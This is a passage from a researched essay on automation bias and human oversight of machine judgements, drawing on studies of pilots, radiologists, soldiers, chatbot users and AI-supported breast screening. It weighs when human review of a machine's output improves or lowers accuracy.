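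Comparing the two levels of constant reliability may not be a better test, because a rational person might check equally often whether the computer misses two faults in sixteen or seven. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out the best pattern of looking for a simulation of this kind by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. They found that the best pattern was the same whatever the reliability, possibly because both error rates were high enough to justify equally frequent checks.

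Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, so they did fall short by Moray's standard. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and it should have become less efficient if growing trust had caused the shortfall. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency was a poor explanation for those results. The effect described by the attention account is therefore real, but there is some doubt about its cause.

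People also differ in whether they know they are taking a risk. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose work Aerossurance summarises, would replace the label "complacency" with the questions of whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether she accepted it. An analyst who has thought about the 100 minutes and skipped the check has accepted the risk, while one who has stopped thinking about errors does not perceive it.

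### How little a clean record proves

To apply the rule, an analyst needs to know the chance of error, which she usually has to estimate from her own experience, and that experience is unreliable here. If a machine is wrong once in 200 outputs and a check catches half of the errors, each check has a 1 in 400 chance of finding one. Even if she checks 200 outputs, she has about a 61% chance of finding no errors, and she may understandably conclude that the machine doesn't make mistakes.

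For the organisation, though, skipping the check makes sense only if the machine is wrong less than once in 2,500 outputs. To be 95% sure of that from her own checks, the analyst would have to check about 15,000 outputs in a row without finding an error, which would take 500 hours. Nobody is going to do that much checking before relaxing. Once she stops checking, she learns only about errors serious enough for someone else to notice. An organisation can get around part of this by planting known errors in the queue.

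*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that treats reliance as a weighing of three things: how likely the model seems to be right, how likely the user thinks she is to be right herself, and what is at stake. Language models make the first harder to judge, because people can mistake fluent, confident prose for a sign of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that people have limited time and mental capacity, so a user may accept the output when checking it would take more than she can spare.

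### Checking that doesn't test anything

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people oversee a coding agent over a series of tasks. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom described becoming complacent. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some knew when they were skipping checks and thought the task didn't need any. Others said they might not notice at the time that they were skipping them.

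The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. The agent wrote its code directly into the participant's file. In each round, one of its solutions was correct, one visibly failed the automatic checks, and one had a *silent defect* (it was wrong but passed the checks). Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or change the code themselves. The researchers recorded the outcomes, messages, test runs and typing, tracked gaze with smart glasses and heart activity with a watch, and asked for ratings of confidence and thoroughness after each task.

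One task was to total members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. The table shows what happened to the silent-defect tasks at each step.

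| What participants did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something the task specifically required | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, including two fixes by other routes | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone checked something in both rounds, but many of the checks could not have found the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

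This supports the attention account only in part. The most relevant result is that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 2010 model would predict this, since a failure makes people watchful and a success relaxes them again. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

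The study shows that people can miss most of a machine's errors even when they have nothing else to do. Its participants missed 61% of the silent defects, whereas people with a single task in the 1993 experiment caught the failures very efficiently. Because participants had no competing task, the study did not test the central claim of the attention account. It also used a single agent that always worked in the same way, so it can't show whether people oversee more autonomous agents less carefully.

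The difference probably comes from what a person has to do to find the error. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its needle has moved, but people will notice a missing refund only if they think to test refunds. Time spent on a task reliably separated successes from failures, but gaze recordings did not. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which is consistent with stopping to think. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

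Inattention can explain why an analyst never opens a ship's track, but not why an analyst who looks at the track carefully asks the wrong question.

Some of the results fit Moray's objection better. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he would have checked more if they had mattered. Another began to suspect a trap after seeing his first-round results and checked more thoroughly, as someone following the rule would after raising his estimate of the error rate. Participants improved between rounds, which suggests that feedback on their own missed errors may help where practice alone doesn't, although they may also just have got better at this kind of task.

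The rule can also estimate the value of a targeted check. Participants who checked something the task specifically required fixed 26 of 40 silent defects, or 65%. In the other 31 cases, participants fixed 2, or about 6%. Some of that gap must come from better programmers and easier tasks. But if the rates are taken at face value, with one error in 200 outputs and a loss of 10,000 minutes per missed error, a targeted check would save the organisation about 32 minutes on average and a generic one about 3. The targeted check would still be better if it took seven minutes instead of two. Neither check is worth doing for an analyst who counts only her own loss of 100 minutes.

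## How a wrong machine answer displaces a right human one

Many errors happen because an analyst skips a check or checks the wrong thing. That doesn't explain why an analyst sometimes reports the machine's wrong answer when she has the right evidence in front of her and could have reached the right answer unaided.

Suppose the tanker analyst opens an alert labelled "probable oil transfer, 87%", but the ship's transponder is faulty. She reads the label before she has formed a view, so it acts as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. She might have put the chance of a transfer at 30% if she had worked from the raw track, but after seeing 87% she may come down only to 60%.

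The label also narrows her search. She looks for a sanctioned ship nearby, because a transfer would need one, and doesn't check whether this transponder has failed before. Nobody will ask her why she agrees with the label, but if she disagrees, she has to explain to her supervisor, and probably to herself, why she knows better than a system that is usually right. She therefore needs strong evidence to reject the label but will accept it on weak evidence.

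Skitka describes two ways people make commission errors, and both fit this account. They either don't look at the other evidence or look at it but discount it. Putting more data on the screen might help an analyst who doesn't look, but not one who discounts what she sees.

It is reasonable to expect some extra justification from an analyst who disagrees with the machine. Suppose she is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the machine is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 18 cases out of 100 the machine is right and she is wrong, and in 8 she is right and the machine is wrong, so when they disagree the machine is right 69% of the time. She would be right more often if she always deferred to the machine than if she never did, but she would lose 8 right answers in every 100. To keep some of those, she has to notice when her evidence in a case is unusually good, which is harder when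 she has anchored on the machine's answer and narrowed her search.

### Wrong instructions beside correct instruments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

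The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The omission errors fit the attention account of complacency. The commission errors are harder to excuse, since a correct instrument was on the same screen. The students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still relied on it too much when they had to act. Surveys of how much analysts trust their tools may therefore be a poor guide to how often they check them.

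Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the job made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it had given more bad instructions made fewer errors, but the causation could run in either direction, because catching a bad instruction also teaches a student that the aid can give them. Students also faced no penalty for pressing a wrong button, and obeying the aid left them more time for the joystick. Still, in Skitka's next experiment, 96 crews of one or two students followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions out of six, and a second crew member made no measurable difference.

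### Radiologists given wrong ratings

Professionals also give up right answers for a machine's wrong ones. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a rating said to be from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

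In a more recent experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI and, for comparison, once without. The last two columns of the table show how often they rated a scan unremarkable when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on it.

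| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most and least experienced mammogram readers were almost equally accurate when the software's suggestion was correct, but the experienced readers were more accurate when it was wrong. A manager who looked only at results from days when the software worked would miss this difference. Inexperienced readers were also more influenced by the software when it rated a scan as more suspicious than it was.

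The drop from about 80% to 20% probably exaggerates the harm. The 80% comes from scans with a correct suggestion, not from radiologists working alone, so the machine's advice may have raised the first figure as well as lowered the second. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. However, the simulation makes the experiment less dependent on the AI systems of 2023, which are now outdated. It measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and better software doesn't change that by itself.

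The brain-scan figures don't have the missing-baseline problem, and they show that the most experienced readers weren't swayed. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings. It may also be easier to dismiss a mark on one artery than to dispute a rating for a whole breast. Experience clearly helps, but the two studies give conflicting evidence on whether it can remove the effect entirely.

Deference is only one reason people change their minds after AI advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments. When they changed the rating itself, some said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, which is what the tool is for, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was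 trust in the AI. A trainee who does this feels surer of her reading without having learned anything new about the image.

### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reversed the order and had people answer before they received any advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

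In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change her answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its opinion was right.

People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared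 with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

The curve shows how easily people shifted their answers, not how often they were wrong to, because about half of the advice was correct. The survey dates from 2022, so its picture of what the public knows about AI is out of date.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for factors such as age, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

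The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about the benefits of AI but much less likely to think it more accurate than people, which seems healthy.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the result, though they say they can't prove it. The result could also have other causes. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did were better at the task than the civilians, scoring 77% in practice against 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but it can't account for the three years between the two surveys, when many people first used chatbots and saw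 their mistakes.

### People also reject good advice

The opposite of over-reliance is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting sound advice from a machine in favour of one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled the system.

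In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues put aversion at 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, far above the rates for following wrong advice. These figures are probably too high to show that aversion was much the bigger problem. They seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those had correct advice. If so, people kept their answers in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, but in many of those rounds they must already have had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

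A rough correction for the cadets assumes that their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. On that assumption, they disagreed with correct advice in about 59 rounds and kept their wrong answer in about half of those (30). They gave in to wrong advice in about one disagreement out of ten. These estimates change a lot if the cadets' real accuracy was higher or lower, and Kahn and colleagues point out that someone who sticks to her answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the machine. The estimates still suggest that the cadets rejected a fair amount of good advice, and that whatever protected them from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

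Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Yet Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. The two results are reasonably consistent if trust depends on whether people can see the errors. An analyst who sees her software label a lighthouse as a tanker may ignore its next ten correct alerts, much as false alarms make people slow to respond to real ones. If the software mislabels a ship plausibly, she has no reason to become wary.

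### What language models add

Language models' mistakes are often plausible because a wrong paragraph has the same grammar, tone and orderly reasoning as a correct one. Human advisers usually show when they are unsure by hesitating, qualifying their answers, or admitting that a question is outside their field. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton business school, says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely identifies a subject as outside its area. People who rely on such signs to decide when to check an answer will therefore find few of them in AI output.

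Models can decline to answer, and some do so more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some models give wrong answers to more than half of these questions.

This rate leaves out everything the model got right, so it differs from an overall error rate. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of an analyst's 100 questions. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 30, she receives 88 answers, of which 18, or about one in five, are wrong. If the second guesses wrongly on 10%, she receives 73 answers, of which three, or about one in 24, are wrong. Both models give 70 correct answers, but she can rely on what the second tells her far more often. She can't tell the first model's 18 wrong guesses from its correct answers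 by reading them.

Guessing is a particular danger when a question has no answer in the documents. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave German soldiers 30 minutes to analyse 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Fourteen had a language-model tool that answered questions and summarised reports, and 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who took nearly four hours on average, set the standard for marking.

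The soldiers with the tool did better overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. Their advantage was mostly on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town. The tool made no measurable difference on questions that called for a longer argument from unclear evidence.

Two of the questions were trick questions to which the correct answer was "none". One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The tool's search got both wrong because it always found some passage that might fit. An analyst tends to ask this sort of question when she already has a theory, so a tool that always returns something will give her support for it. The experiment didn't measure how often soldiers adopted a wrong answer, and its software is now old,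 but any model that guesses instead of abstaining has much the same fault.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's wrong answers. They call it *cognitive surrender* when someone adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

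In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now out of date, but this hardly matters because hidden instructions determined its answers. For each question, it gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

People with access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both figures include questions on which they did not consult it.

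The chatbot's wrong answers displaced right ones in roughly one consultation out of four, assuming that the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. They may well have asked because they were stuck, in which case the true figure is lower. The estimate comes from the drop in accuracy, which was 14.3 percentage points over all questions. If the wrong chatbot affected only the 52.8% of questions on which people consulted it, the loss was about 27 points on those questions. The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot talked people out of the right answer, because people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong anyway, often no doubt with the same tempting answer.

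The word "surrender" also slightly overstates the evidence. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer a person followed as surrender, even if she thought it through and found it convincing. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the experiments don't show. People seem mostly to have believed what they read. Those with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

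A Princeton paper from February 2026, which Defense One quotes, also found that a popular chatbot's default replies made people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. The German soldiers with the AI tool, however, were no more confident than those without it. Having to cite a source for their answers in the first part of the task may have kept the soldiers aware of the limits of the evidence.

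None of this proves that fluent prose misleads people more than a bare number or label would. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but finds no study that tested it directly. Shaw and Nave did not test it either, because they gave every wrong answer an explanation.

### Time and stakes

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%), but they were less able to come up with a better answer. When hurried people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overruled it and answered correctly only about 6% of the time. In another 14% of cases they overruled it and were still wrong, which includes running out of time. An analyst with too little time may therefore distrust an answer but be unable to produce a better one.

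Difficulty had a small effect on acceptance in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined less time with better-hidden features.

Higher stakes might make people more or less likely to follow a machine's advice. Earlier research cited by Horowitz and Kahn found that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which would lead them to reject some good advice along with the bad. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from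 wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

People did better with payment and feedback, but the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered their accuracy by about the same proportion. Without payment and feedback, people got 42.4% right on a question with no chatbot and 30.7% on questions where the chatbot was wrong, a relative loss of 28%. With payment and feedback, they got 64.2% and 45.5% right, a relative loss of 29%. Much of the improvement may have come from people working harder on the problems themselves. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the similarity between the two losses may be partly luck.

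The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and the difference matters for analysts. Their work already has stakes far above 20 cents, but the tanker analyst doesn't find out within seconds of each judgement whether the ship really took on oil, and often she never finds out.

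## When the machine does better without the analyst

An analyst who can't tell when the machine is wrong, and rarely finds out later, may do more harm than good by checking it. If the machine's judgments are more accurate than the analyst's, an analyst with the power to overrule it will often make its results worse. This is the strongest argument for handing pattern-finding over to the machine completely, and it is consistent with everything known about over-reliance.

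### When a human check pays

A reviewer changes a result only when she overrules the machine. Her review therefore improves accuracy only if she makes more correct overrides than wrong ones, which means that

(share of machine errors she fixes) × (machine's error rate) > (share of correct outputs she overturns) × (machine's accuracy)

Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 cases, fixes 40% of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct outputs. If the machine is 95% accurate, she fixes 20 of its 50 errors but overturns about 29 of its 950 correct outputs, so her review adds about 9 errors overall. If the machine is 85% accurate, she fixes 60 of its 150 errors and overturns about 26 of its 850 correct outputs, so her review removes about 34 errors overall.

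The reviewer is equally skilled in both examples. Her corrections and mistakes cancel out when the machine is about 93% accurate, and above that her review lowers accuracy. With a 99% accurate machine, she would have to overturn fewer than one in 250 correct outputs to improve accuracy, which is hard for a reviewer who is also expected to be sceptical.

This calculation counts all mistakes equally. If each error she fixes would have been twice as harmful as each one she introduces, her review of the 95% accurate machine is worth having after all. In a cancer clinic, wrongly dismissing a correct alarm usually does more harm than adding a false one.

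### Combinations against the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The table compares the combination with people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

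| Experiments | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't. Most pattern-finding is a decision between fixed options, such as whether a ship is a tanker or whether a scan shows a tumour.

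Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In one set of experiments they cite, an AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

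People working with AI still did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). An agency whose analysts work unaided would therefore probably benefit from giving them a good pattern detector, even if letting the detector decide would help more. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so we can learn little from the results about other ways of sharing the work.

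The same team has since built an automated review that covers only generative AI, such as language models. In its October 2026 run, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35) (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain this. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

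### Do the experiments sell people short?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical experiment, participants completed about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. With feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they tended to do worse (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

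The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. The *g* was 0.30 for explanations with feedback and −0.31 for explanations without it. A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out which answers were correct. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so some other difference between them may be responsible.

Conversation may also work better than one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. Talking to GPT-4o improved people's results by an estimated 24 percentage points, and talking to Llama improved them by an estimated 16. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions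 that the AI couldn't answer by itself.

When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to experiments in which people only received AI advice with an explanation, the benefit disappeared wherever the AI was wrong, and people with advice did worse than people without it on every such question. Most alerts reach analysts in this one-way form, so analysts might gain more from a tool they can question than from a more accurate one they can't. But both chatbots in the study are old. A stronger model would make fewer errors for a person to catch, and the study doesn't measure how much of the gain would remain.

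*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who used a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

Newer systems do well on harder tests. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) puts the system's score at 83%. The cases were simulated, and general physicians would often refer such patients to a specialist. But if the result carries over to real patients, these cases belong in the last row of the table, where adding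 a person tends to lower accuracy.

### Radiologists with a better machine

Radiologists can fail to benefit from a machine that is more accurate than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimate of the probability of each condition, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

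The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history improved it by about 4%. The radiologists moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's when they saw them. This made them more accurate when the AI's estimates strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and less accurate when those estimates were uncertain.

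Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same image. Suppose a faint shadow makes the radiologist mildly suspicious and slightly raises the software's estimate of the risk of disease. The software's estimate adds little, because it is based on the same shadow, but the radiologist takes it as confirmation and becomes more worried than the evidence justifies.

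Other experiments have found that radiologists follow wrong ratings too readily. A radiologist can give good advice too little weight on average and still be misled by an uncertain or wrong estimate, so the findings are compatible. Telling radiologists to trust the machine more, or less, would fix only part of the problem.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behaved. For one common finding, the best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its estimate. Even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, radiologists were needed in only 51% of cases. The AI dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray, while the five specialists also had the clinical history, so radiologists might be needed less often with a current system.

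The radiologists still had something to add, since a statistical formula that combined their assessments with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone. But *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further knowledge of how the human's and the AI's judgements relate, no fixed rule for combining them is reliably safe unless it amounts to following one of them. The theorem leaves room for an arrangement in which one partner decides only the "obvious" cases, and breast screening programmes have started to test something like this.

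### Which mammograms people still read

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this or to AI-supported screening, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the software replaced only some of the second readings.

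The trial's main question was whether this would lead to more *interval cancers*, cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the answer in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

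| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which is about what the design would produce. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, so ten readings in the standard programme would become about five and a half.

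The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided to accept a rise of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse by that standard. The improvement in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance. MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two without it. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show what the remaining radiologist contributed.

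A Spanish trial went further by letting software declare low-risk mammograms normal with no human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with its help, according to cancer.fr. The software alone cleared 19,917 of 31,301 mammograms, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with standard reading. The strategy found over 15% more cancers but also recalled about 14% more women for further tests, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

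Two radiologists also read every mammogram in this trial as usual, so no woman depended on the software alone. This let the researchers count the cancers that the radiologists caught and the software missed. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed would be found only later.

### Where a handover is safe

The case for removing the human check depends on whether the machine's accuracy is known, the data stay much the same, and its errors are discovered. Breast screening comes close to meeting all three conditions. Tumours don't change their appearance in response to the software, and many of the missed ones are found within a couple of years.

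Even there, a clinic can't assume that software will be as accurate with its patients as it was elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averaged the results of many studies of software reading scans alone. The software had about a 0.89 chance of ranking a random cancer above a random healthy scan, but in a new programme that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Software updates can also change accuracy. In Norwegian data, an older version of one program gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%.

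Counting objects is another good candidate. If an agency wants to know how many tankers are anchored off a port each day, someone can check the machine's counts by hand on a sample of the images. The tankers will look much the same next month, unless someone is trying to hide them.

If somebody is trying to deceive the machine, last year's accuracy figure measures only how well it handled last year's tricks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 vessel records are ordinary and the machine gets 98% of them right, while the other 100 involve deception and it gets only 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, so the reviewer from the first example would get about 5 fewer records right than the machine if she checked everything. If she checked only the deceptive records, she would get about 14 more right, assuming the smugglers don't fool her too. But a record that successfully deceives the machine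 looks like an ordinary one, so she may not know which 100 to check.

Some questions, such as why a tanker stopped transmitting, may never get a reliable answer, and the outcome of a ten-year forecast is known too late to help correct the software. Without answers, nobody can work out how many of the machine's errors a reviewer fixes or how many of its correct outputs she makes wrong.

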